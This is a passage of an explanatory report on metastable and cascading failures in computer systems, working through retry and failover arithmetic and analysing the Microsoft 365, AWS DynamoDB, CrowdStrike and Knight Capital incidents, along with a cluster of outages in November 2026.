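A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. It starts from a vulnerable state, in which the system works normally but has too little spare capacity for the extra load that recovery would create. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system, and a sustaining loop keeps it overloaded.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. A brief fault slows it until requests time out, which means the senders stop waiting for a reply. If each sender tries again three times, 800 requests a second can become 3,200 attempts. The fault may last only a minute, but after engineers repair it, the service still receives more than three times the load it can handle, so requests keep timing out and senders keep retrying.

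By this worst-case count, a service can get stuck whenever

requests × (1 + retries) > capacity

With three retries, that is true of any demand above 250 requests a second. To rule out the problem with spare capacity alone, an owner would have to leave three-quarters of the service's total capacity idle. At 800 requests a second, the service looks healthy because a fifth of its capacity is free, but demand is well above the 250 threshold.

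The service stays down because it spends much of its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, or on extra copies of requests it has already answered. Without this waste, retries would not sustain the overload, because the service would clear 1,000 requests a second while only 800 new ones arrived, and the backlog would shrink. Once more than a fifth of its work is wasted, it completes fewer than 800 useful requests a second and the backlog grows.

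*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a failure of this kind. The server can handle an average of ten requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Senders wait nine seconds for a reply and retry up to three times. In the simulation, traffic rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue still had not emptied.

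At ten requests a second, the server needs nine seconds to clear a queue of 90, so anyone who joins behind those 90 will probably give up before the server reaches them. In the model, the expected recovery time also rises sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests, although an engineer might well add room to turn fewer people away.

When Alvaro and colleagues cut the traffic to eight requests a second, the queue cleared quickly. The worst-case formula would not have predicted this, because eight requests with three retries each still make 32 attempts a second. Some requests presumably succeeded before using up their retries. The formula therefore identifies services that could get stuck, though many may never do so.

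### Failover without enough to spare

Failover can produce a similar collapse without any retries. If a hypothetical group of 100 servers shared work equally and ran at 70 per cent of capacity, losing more than 30 of them would overload the rest.

Fourteen of a group's 100 servers go offline for maintenance, which raises the load on the others to 81 per cent. Traffic then rises by 15 per cent, and the load reaches 94 per cent. Customers have noticed nothing, but the group can now lose only five more servers. If six fail, the remaining 80 are overloaded. As each one drops out, failover passes its share to the others, until they have all failed.

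Without the maintenance, the same rise in traffic and six failures would have left the servers at 86 per cent. The person who approved the maintenance and the person who planned for the traffic could each have been right about their own part.

Engineers also can't restart the servers one by one under full traffic, because the first would receive the traffic meant for the whole group and fail again. They have to either bring back 81 servers before admitting anyone or turn most users away at first. With 20 servers running, they can admit only a quarter of the traffic.

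### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

The day before the American ground stop, organisations around the world lost access to their email. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, depends on gateway servers that accept connections from users and pass them on. In a report published on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a latent defect in the Windows software on those servers. Standard Windows computers did not have the defect.

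Microsoft had introduced the defect in a fix that it began deploying in July. The fix reached servers worldwide over several weeks and did no visible harm for more than three months. The defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for exclusive access to the same resource. Under certain traffic, this used up a server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding.

Newer servers with more processor cores were more susceptible, probably because they run more tasks at once. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* reports that Microsoft's load tests mostly used older, less powerful machines and traffic that differed from real traffic. A server could therefore pass these tests and still behave differently on a busy day in November.

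Microsoft has two gateway systems, so one can take over from the other. Early on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, its chat and meeting service, switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already offline. On 16 November Microsoft blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day, but in its final report it attributed the lost capacity to planned maintenance. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* adds that staff were installing a new version of the service. North American traffic was at its peak about 15 hours after Teams switched gateways.

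| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams switches to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The main disruption begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that the problem is missing servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The active disruption ends |
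| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

According to Microsoft, the gateway would normally have coped with the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the peak together. The defect removed a safety margin that the company thought it had. In the invented example, servers at 94 per cent of capacity could tolerate five more failures. If a defect made them fail at 90 per cent, the collapse would begin with no further failures.

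Automatic recovery then spread the failure. As servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their requests to others, which became overloaded and stopped too. When North America ran out of capacity, the system sent traffic to other regions. Microsoft had divided the network into partitions to contain failures, but a separate fault prevented them from working, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers were unresponsive, a figure the final report gives for North America.

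The recovery took most of a day. When engineers brought servers back, a large backlog of traffic hit them and they failed again. The usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly remove one that was months old, so engineers had to write an update. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, they then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to the group.

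The returning servers' repeated failures look like a metastable loop, but part of the delay was ordinary repair work, because the defect was still present and the stopped servers needed a restart in any case. Microsoft's figures do not separate the delay due to repairs from the delay due to the apparent loop.

The outage also affected hospitals. In Britain, some cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*. During the outage, Microsoft described the cause as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and its final report again ruled out an attack and the use of AI tools. Both statements rest on the company's own investigation. Microsoft first blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity and later replaced that with a much fuller explanation, but it did not change its position on attacks or AI.

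Failover and retries also limited the damage. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway and recovered before Exchange Online did. Email systems keep trying to deliver a message when the recipient's server does not answer, and Microsoft extended this retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Microsoft found no permanent loss of business messages, but some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes unused for over 30 days expired. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* therefore slightly overstates the recovery when it says that no email was lost.

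The planned repairs mostly restrict automatic recovery. Microsoft intends to change how it distributes traffic so that failures do not cascade, shrink its failure zones, partition the gateway's capacity, and change what Teams does when its own route fails. IBTimes UK also describes internal memos about load shedding and a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. For comparison, engineers took three hours on 12 November to establish that traffic had not surged.

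### The AWS outage of October 2025

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, a conflict between automated processes started an outage, and other automated processes prolonged it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes each step. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of machines.

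A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic, and programs called Enactors apply each plan to the directory. AWS runs three Enactors independently, in separate locations, so that updates continue if one fails.

Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor fell far behind and kept retrying its updates. Another finished applying a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then applied its old plan over the newer one. It had checked at the start that its plan was up to date, but that check was out of date by then. The clean-up deleted the old plan, along with every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the directory in a state that no Enactor could repair, so staff had to correct it by hand.

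Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to finish in the wrong order. Running more than one Enactor protected AWS against the loss of any one of them, but it also made this collision possible. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies here, but AWS still needed the redundancy, because with only one Enactor a single failure would have stopped every update.

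AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after they had disappeared. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of it came after the original fault had gone. Servers customers were already renting kept running throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones.

The delay began with a program that manages the physical servers. It holds a lease on each server and needs the DynamoDB database to renew it every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, leases expired across the region. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". This is the clearest example of a metastable failure in either company's outage, because the loop continued after the database had recovered.

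AWS has not published the numbers, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the program has to renew 10,000 leases, can complete 1,000 a minute, and abandons any attempt that takes more than five minutes. If it works on all of them at once, each renewal would take ten minutes, so it abandons them all after five. If it works in batches of 1,000, it renews them all in ten minutes.

AWS's engineers did something similar. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting the programs in selected places, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. The engineers had been cautious because they had no established procedure for this situation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticizes the summary for overlooking why the outage took so long to resolve. The missing procedure explains at least part of the delay.

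A third system, the automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic, then began removing working equipment from service. AWS was starting new servers faster than it could send them their network settings, so the checks alternately failed and passed, and the system repeatedly removed equipment and restored it moments later. This overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

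A smaller failure that night resembles the ones Wiener worried about. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass an account system if that system did not respond. Instead, the account system returned incorrect responses, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It also promised to test how the lease system recovers, limit new work based on the length of the queue, and cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

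That cap suits AWS's problem better than Microsoft's. AWS's checks removed healthy machines, so keeping them in service would have helped. Most of Microsoft's missing servers had stopped responding, so a rule against removing them would have sent users to machines that could not answer. Someone has to know which situation is more likely before programming a system to ignore or act on a bad health report.

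### The dispute over what causes the loop

The standard account defines a metastable failure as an overload that sustains itself, and classifies cases by whether the trigger and the feedback loop that sustains it add work or reduce capacity. In AWS's lease system, the trigger was the loss of access to a database, and the loop added work.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that this describes symptoms, and they locate the cause in how the parts interact. Each part responds to a shock with actions meant to stabilise it, but these disturb another part, which responds in turn. For instance, a sender's retries slow the server, which triggers more retries. A system can contain such a cycle for years without trouble. It fails when its scheduling, the order in which it does its work, favours the disturbing actions over the stabilising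 ones.

The main example from Farahbakhsh and colleagues is a server that can process 35 requests in each step of a simulation and normally receives 30. Senders retry every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit, even after demand returns to 30. The usual remedy is to turn customers away. They argue that the server should instead keep new requests and retries in separate queues and handle the new ones first. The server can then process all 30 new requests in each step, so they no longer time out, and use its remaining capacity on the backlog.

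The example of 1,000 requests a second supports them, because the service had enough capacity for everyone but used it on the wrong work. However, their remedy needs a server that can distinguish retries from new requests, and it can't help if new requests alone exceed capacity. Microsoft's gateway had lost more than 80 per cent of its North American servers, and the rest would have been too few however the queue was ordered.

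They also say that the standard account misses failures that do not look like overload. In one of their cases, the number of active servers at a large gaming company kept rising and falling. They had access to the company's internal report, so outsiders cannot easily check this case. But AWS published a similar one, in which health checks repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. Defining metastable failure as overload may therefore be too narrow, although AWS's oscillation eventually overloaded the checking system.

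### Limiting retries and refusing work

Even if each of the 800 requests in the example is retried only once, the service receives 1,600 attempts a second, well above its capacity of 1,000. It has room for 200 retries a second, or one for every four requests. Capping retries at 10 per cent of normal traffic would keep the total at 880. Limits matter even more where programs call one another in a chain. If three programs in a row each make up to four attempts, one customer's request can reach the last service 64 times.

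Senders can also space out their retries, for example by waiting one second, then two, then four. This gives a service time to recover from a brief fault. It helps less in a long one, because if every request keeps failing, three retries per request still bring the total to 3,200 attempts a second, however far apart they are. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that increasingly long waits prevented the failure in their simulation but slowed replies. They also note that limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the danger.

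The owner of a service often doesn't control the programs that call it. Someone who writes such a program may get a faster answer by retrying aggressively, and bears little of the harm if everyone does the same. Load shedding, which for a computer service means refusing some requests, doesn't depend on callers retrying less. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, the server recovered when the researchers held back about one new request in six.

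Refusing a request also takes work. Suppose 3,200 requests arrive each second at a service that can handle 1,000. If a refusal takes a tenth of the effort of a proper answer, the service can still answer about 756. If it takes three-tenths, the service can answer only about 57, because refusals use up nearly all its capacity. Engineers therefore try to refuse requests before the service has done much work on them.

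Someone must also decide whose work to refuse. On 20 October, AWS held back background jobs to protect requests that needed an immediate answer. A hospital and a game may send a cloud company requests that look identical, and the company can give the hospital priority only if someone has told it which requests are the hospital's.

### Software circuit breakers and isolated groups

A software circuit breaker temporarily stops sending requests to a failing service. It might stop when half of recent requests have failed, wait 30 seconds, and then send a few test requests before letting the rest through. If all the callers do this, a service that handles 1,000 requests a second can clear 30,000 from its queue during the pause. Callers that would have retried three times for each customer don't retry at all, and they get an immediate refusal instead of a long wait.

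The breaker relies on the same sort of evidence as AWS's health checks and can be wrong in the same way. Suppose one of a service's ten parts breaks down and a tenth of all requests fail. A breaker set to trip at a 5 per cent failure rate would cut callers off from the nine working parts too, while one set at 50 per cent would let the failures continue. Thousands of breakers can also restart the overload if their pauses end at the same second, so it is safer to vary the length of the pause.

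A breaker is most useful when the caller has a fallback. An online shop that can't reach its recommendation service can show a standard list of products. If it can't reach its payment service, the breaker protects that service from more traffic, but the shop still can't complete sales.

Isolated groups limit the damage whatever the cause. If the 100 servers form ten groups of ten, and each user belongs to one group, a collapse in one group affects a tenth of the users. The drawback, as with the ten towns with separate generators, is that failures are more frequent because groups can't share capacity. At 70 per cent load, if every server independently has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action, a single shared pool would practically never be overloaded, but at least one of the ten groups would be overloaded about 12 per cent of the time.

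Owners may then be tempted to let traffic cross between groups in an emergency, which brings back the danger the groups were meant to remove. Microsoft's traffic system sent requests abroad when North America had no capacity left. Keeping the failure in North America would have meant leaving users there without service while servers in Europe still had room. That would have been hard to defend to those users, but it would probably have been the right decision on 12 November.

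Isolation can also fail through a dependency that nobody has noticed. AWS separates its regions, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them in October 2025. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, its data warehouse, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made Redshift look up users' groups in the northern Virginia region. AWS could have found this dependency by cutting off northern Virginia in a test and checking what stopped working elsewhere.

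### The faults that nobody reports

A defender of automatic recovery can reply that both outages are a biased sample. AWS promises a public summary only when an issue has broad and significant impact on customers, so none appears when a server fails and another takes over. Automation also does work that people could hardly do by hand. AWS says DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of directory entries and automatically keeps them up to date as machines fail and capacity changes.

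Alvaro and colleagues take a similar view, calling retries an excellent remedy for temporary faults and metastable failures rare. But they also say that metastability is a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. A type of failure can be rare overall and still common among the outages that get reported. Dobson's power lines were similar, in that most cascades stopped immediately and a few continued.

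How much downtime recovery programs prevent on balance depends on numbers that companies rarely publish. Suppose failover absorbs 1,000 faults a year, each of which would have cut off 1 per cent of users for ten minutes, but once every five years it turns a one-hour total outage into a 24-hour one. It prevents the equivalent of 100 minutes of total outage a year, but the extra 23 hours average 276 minutes a year, so it causes more downtime than it prevents. If it absorbs 5,000 faults a year instead, it prevents 500 minutes, well above the 276 it adds.

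The two outages are better evidence on the narrower question of whether machines contain faults sooner than people could. Wildavsky's side expects that they do, and for small faults that is very likely true. In the largest failures at both companies, automatic processes enlarged or prolonged the damage, and engineers ended it by restraining those processes. AWS's engineers limited the lease system's work and turned off a failover. Microsoft's engineers had to hold traffic back from servers that the company's traffic system would have overloaded. This evidence favours limits on how much work a recovery program may create and how much capacity it may remove, though few people would take it as a reason to give up the automation.

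What a company learns from the faults its programs recover from also matters. According to an internal memo described by IBTimes UK, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the component behind the outage had been through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. Those failures could be counted as successful recoveries, but they were also chances to measure how close the gateway came to running out of spare capacity. A company that records only whether customers noticed will miss those chances.

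## Do shared components make separate systems fail together?

If two systems fail independently and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time, both will be out of action together only 0.01 per cent of the time. They fail together more often if they share a supplier, a power source or a piece of software.

Suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause that stops both, and the rest are independent. The two systems are then out together for

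0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

of the time, about eleven times as often. A third system exposed to the same cause would barely help, because all three would still be out 0.10 per cent of the time. Halving the shared part, from a tenth of failures to a twentieth, would bring the figure for two systems down to 0.06 per cent. Even without that improvement, the pair is out together only about a ninth as often as a single system is out, so redundancy still helps, though far less than its owner expected.

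### Separate authors, similar mistakes

One way to avoid a shared flaw is to have different people write the main program and the backup. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

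Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some inputs were hard for everybody, so students who worked separately made mistakes in the same places. Professional teams might have done better, but they would also have found some cases harder than others.

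Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 350 AI language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design tended to make the same errors, but the more accurate models did so even when they came from different developers.

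Some of that agreement may come from errors in the test's official answers. If an official answer is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right one. Even so, a second model bought to check the first will probably miss many of the same errors.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one crop and can lose everything to one disease. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 per cent of the time, independently. All five will reject her about once in 3,000 cases. If they all adopt one program that makes half as many mistakes, all five will reject her one time in ten. Using a mathematical model, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a program can also lead employers to hire worse people overall, even though the program is more accurate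 than each firm's own judgement.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers' Windows machines a small file describing new things for Falcon to look for. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, but halts the whole machine when part of the kernel does the same.

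According to the analysis CrowdStrike published that August, the new file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier files accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon had never tried to read it. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the problem for the same reason.

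The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines by then. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians could not repair them remotely and had to start each one in a restricted mode to delete the file.

This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to the US Congressional Research Service, which Business Standard cites. The service attributed the wide disruption to dependence on outside technology providers. The percentage is misleading because the crashes were not random. If 1 per cent of all check-in computers failed at random, an airport with 50 would usually lose one or none. An airline that had put Falcon on every Windows machine could lose all of them, including the spares. Few people run Falcon at home, so the damage was concentrated in organisations such as airlines, banks and hospitals.

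Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost $5.4 billion directly, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike blames much of that loss on Delta's slow recovery. Parametrix sells protection against such events and Delta wants compensation, so both have an interest in a large figure. But the $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies and most of the world outside the United States.

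### Five more outages in November 2026

Many people suspected another shared cause in November 2026, when five more large organisations had trouble within days of the Microsoft outage and the ground stop. The Los Angeles Times's *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* collects most of the official explanations, and The New Indian Express's *Who's minding the tolling bells?* gives a dated list.

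| Organisation | Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Payments, including some involving other banks | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Crew and flight planning | No detailed cause, but no sign of a cyberattack |
| Apple | 17 November | iCloud, Apple Pay, App Store and others | An internal update |
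| Marriott | 17 November | Sign-ins on its website and app | An unspecified technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17–20 November | An internal network for classified information | Trouble during routine maintenance |

Officials said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Commentators suggested coincidence, hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had helped to find, or some component that the organisations shared.

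### The case for coincidence

The best evidence for coincidence comes from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services. It records a large outage, meaning more than 50,000 American complaints about one company in a day, a little more than once a week (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). That week it recorded four. If large outages happened at random, 1.1 times a week on average, about one week in 40 would have four or more, which is about one week a year.

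T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. The Downdetector figures don't support him. However, two other weeks in the previous year had more than four large outages, which is more than chance would usually produce, so large outages seem to cluster somewhat even in years without a scare. One of those weeks was Christmas week, when a surge in demand might strain many services at once.

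The answer also depends on what counts as an outage. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan judged this run the worst since August 2013. Newspapers also listed failures such as Marriott's sign-in problem, which might have received little attention in a quieter week. The American banks should perhaps count as one failure with a small cascade. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) says that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages, but The New Indian Express describes the trouble at the other banks as spreading from JPMorgan.

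Complaints can exaggerate the number of failures too. Downdetector flagged 67 American services on 17 November, compared with 16 on a typical day, but its data don't show causes. During the Microsoft outage, complaints about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, thinks Gmail users' messages to Outlook users were bouncing back and the senders blamed Gmail.

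### The case for hurried patching

AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people did, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations are rushing to install patches, which are software changes that repair flaws. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one breakage would rise from under 2 per cent to about 13 per cent, even if each fix were made as carefully as before.

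Patching has probably also become less careful. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, says in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that everything else depends on, so a mistake in one can stop many programs.

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. The agency mentioned only maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up after people patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. "That is what has happened at the NSA today," he said. The NSA's network does not connect to the public internet, but this did not protect it from a faulty change made inside.

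The evidence that rushed patches caused the bank outages is second-hand. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the patches in private talks with members of Congress. Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, did not verify this. Forlini reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also linked the outages to patches. JPMorgan mentioned only a software bug. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, called the outage "an isolated incident", though his agency planned to check what the bank had told it.

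Apple blamed an update but didn't say what it was for, and neither United nor Marriott gave enough detail for outsiders to judge the cause. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) nevertheless calls the outages the first true wave of unintended consequences of powerful AI. The first cause it lists is the FAA's replacement of old copper wires, which has nothing to do with AI.

Later findings have weakened the patching explanation for the two largest failures. In its preliminary analysis, the FAA blamed a badly installed router, and the fix behind Microsoft's outage dated from July, so it was not rushed out at the last minute. In early December, Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* described all the failures in the wave as unrelated.

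The timing also fits poorly with the patching explanation. Microsoft released a record number of fixes in October, yet Downdetector called the month quiet. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because organisations may have taken weeks to install the fixes, and they also handle patches from other vendors. A better test would compare outage rates between organisations that patched immediately and similar ones that waited.

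Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the rush to peak and then subside as organisations repair the underlying flaws. That would support Wildavsky's view, since widely used software would become safer through a burst of small failures. The decline depends on people repairing old flaws faster than they write new ones, and AI tools also help them write software faster.

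### The case for a shared dependency

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told TechRadar that the affected services share a lot of "plumbing", including cloud providers, directories and networking equipment. This is true of large organisations in general, so it explains how a shared failure could happen but doesn't show that one did. Nobody has named a component that failed at all five, and the official explanations mostly involve different components.

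A shared component can cause separate failures without breaking down itself. If researchers find a flaw in PHP, thousands of organisations have to change their systems in the same few weeks, and some will make their own mistakes. Officials could therefore be right that no single fault connected the outages, even if commentators are also right that several came from the same pressure to patch. Secretary of State Marco Rubio came close to saying both when he said there was no evidence of a connection but that companies' patches were causing short-term disruption.

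Hurried patching probably brought down the NSA's network and may have contributed to the bank failure. The other failures in the cluster can be explained without a common cause.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if no harm appears. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon itself, but not the small files, which were meant to reach them quickly. After the crashes, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for those files.

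Staged rollouts work well against faults that appear quickly and on most machines. They are weaker against latent defects such as the one in Microsoft's July fix, which went undetected during a rollout lasting several weeks. The first group of machines also has to resemble the rest. If engineers choose their newest or least important computers, they may learn little about the older ones that run payroll.

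Delaying a software update is dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. Suppose a company has 100,000 computers and a patch has a one in 200 chance of disabling every machine it reaches for a day. Installing it everywhere at once would lose an average of 500 machine-days of work. Trying it on 1,000 machines first cuts that average to five, but leaves the other 99,000 exposed for longer. If attackers break into 0.1 per cent of exposed machines each day and each break-in loses ten machine-days of work, a one-day wait loses 990 machine-days, so the company should install the patch everywhere at once. A one-hour wait loses only about 41, so in that case the staged release is much better.

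Waiting an hour between updating the first machines and the rest would have been enough to catch the faulty CrowdStrike file, which crashed machines almost immediately. But releasing a patch to some machines first may also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it repairs. "It's not fine" in the Los Angeles Times describes a Google report that hackers are using AI to scan updates and build attacks on the flaws they fix, without human involvement. The faster hackers can do this, the riskier each hour of delay becomes for machines still waiting for the patch.

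Companies can reduce the conflict by rushing only the patches that matter most. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Vicens and Anand that of the about 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about one in 73. Most patches could probably have waited for proper tests. But companies often learn which flaws attackers are using only after someone has been attacked, so they will still rush some patches unnecessarily and delay a few they needed at once.

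Some operators cannot follow either timetable. Business Standard points out that railways and energy companies can't simply turn their systems off to install a patch. They may need spare equipment to run the service while engineers update the main system. The spares would then justify their cost by allowing careful maintenance as well as by taking over in a breakdown.

### Buying from more than one supplier

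Releasing a change in stages doesn't catch a fault that stays hidden until every machine has the change. Using more than one supplier still limits the damage, because a flaw in one company's product leaves the others working. A hospital with Falcon on half of its computers and a rival product on the rest would have kept half of them running on 19 July 2024.

Splitting a hospital's computers between two products doesn't reduce the average number of machines that fail. If each product has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a hospital with one product has a 1 per cent chance of losing every computer. A hospital split evenly between two has about a 2 per cent chance of losing half its computers and a 0.01 per cent chance of losing them all. The split helps if half the computers can handle urgent patients. But if reception runs on one product, medical records run on the other,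 and the hospital cannot work without both, it would stop about twice as often.

Using two suppliers also requires two contracts and two sets of skills, and it creates connections between products that neither company fully controls. The FAA's network failed at such a connection, between Juniper's new routers and Cisco's older ones. Hindustan Times reports that the two makes could work together if technicians integrated them properly, according to Duffy and a Cisco post-mortem. The planned modernisation would convert more than 3,600 routers to Juniper equipment, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. That would remove many of the connections between the two makes, but a single flaw in Juniper's software could then affect almost every site.

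Using two different products protects a network better against accidents than against attacks. An attacker who needs only one way in can look for flaws in both products, and the owner has to patch both. Using two products also helps less when their suppliers share a dependency, such as servers rented from the same cloud company. The programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote were different but still failed together on the hard cases.

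Sharing components has advantages, as Wildavsky's side can fairly argue. A specialist company usually writes better security software than a hospital could, and one repair fixes a flaw for every customer. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 3 per cent chance of a serious failure every year if they use their own software. If they share a product instead, there is a 1 per cent chance every year that they all fail together. Sharing then cuts the average from 30 failures a year to 10, and it is the better choice unless failing together makes each failure more than three times as damaging.

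The CrowdStrike crash shows how the cost could rise that much. Technicians had to fix machines one at a time, and thousands of organisations needed them on the same weekend. An airline choosing security software has little reason to consider this, because its choice would hardly change how many other organisations need technicians at the same time.

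## Can people intervene before the damage is done?

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then technicians could only repair machines that had already crashed. To prevent a loss, people have to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, do it, and wait for the action to take effect. The harm continues all the while, so

loss = harm per minute × (notice + diagnose + decide + act + take effect)

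Suppose a fault costs $1,000 a minute and the five steps take 2, 30, 5, 1 and 2 minutes. The loss is $40,000, and diagnosis accounts for $30,000 of it. Halving the time to notice the fault would save $1,000, while halving the time to diagnose it would save $15,000. A faster alarm is therefore a poor investment if staff still need half an hour to work out what it means.

The slowest step in intervening varies. Microsoft's engineers took three hours to establish that they were short of servers. In Spain, staff struggled to act in time because they had to switch the reactors by hand.

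Sometimes people can intervene before they diagnose the fault. If the staff in the example stop the machine without knowing what is wrong with it, the fault costs $10,000 plus whatever they lose while the machine is idle, instead of $40,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because one server was missing an update. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

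Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The company was updating it for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

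Power Peg was also defective, because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled when an order was complete and had not tested the old code afterwards. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

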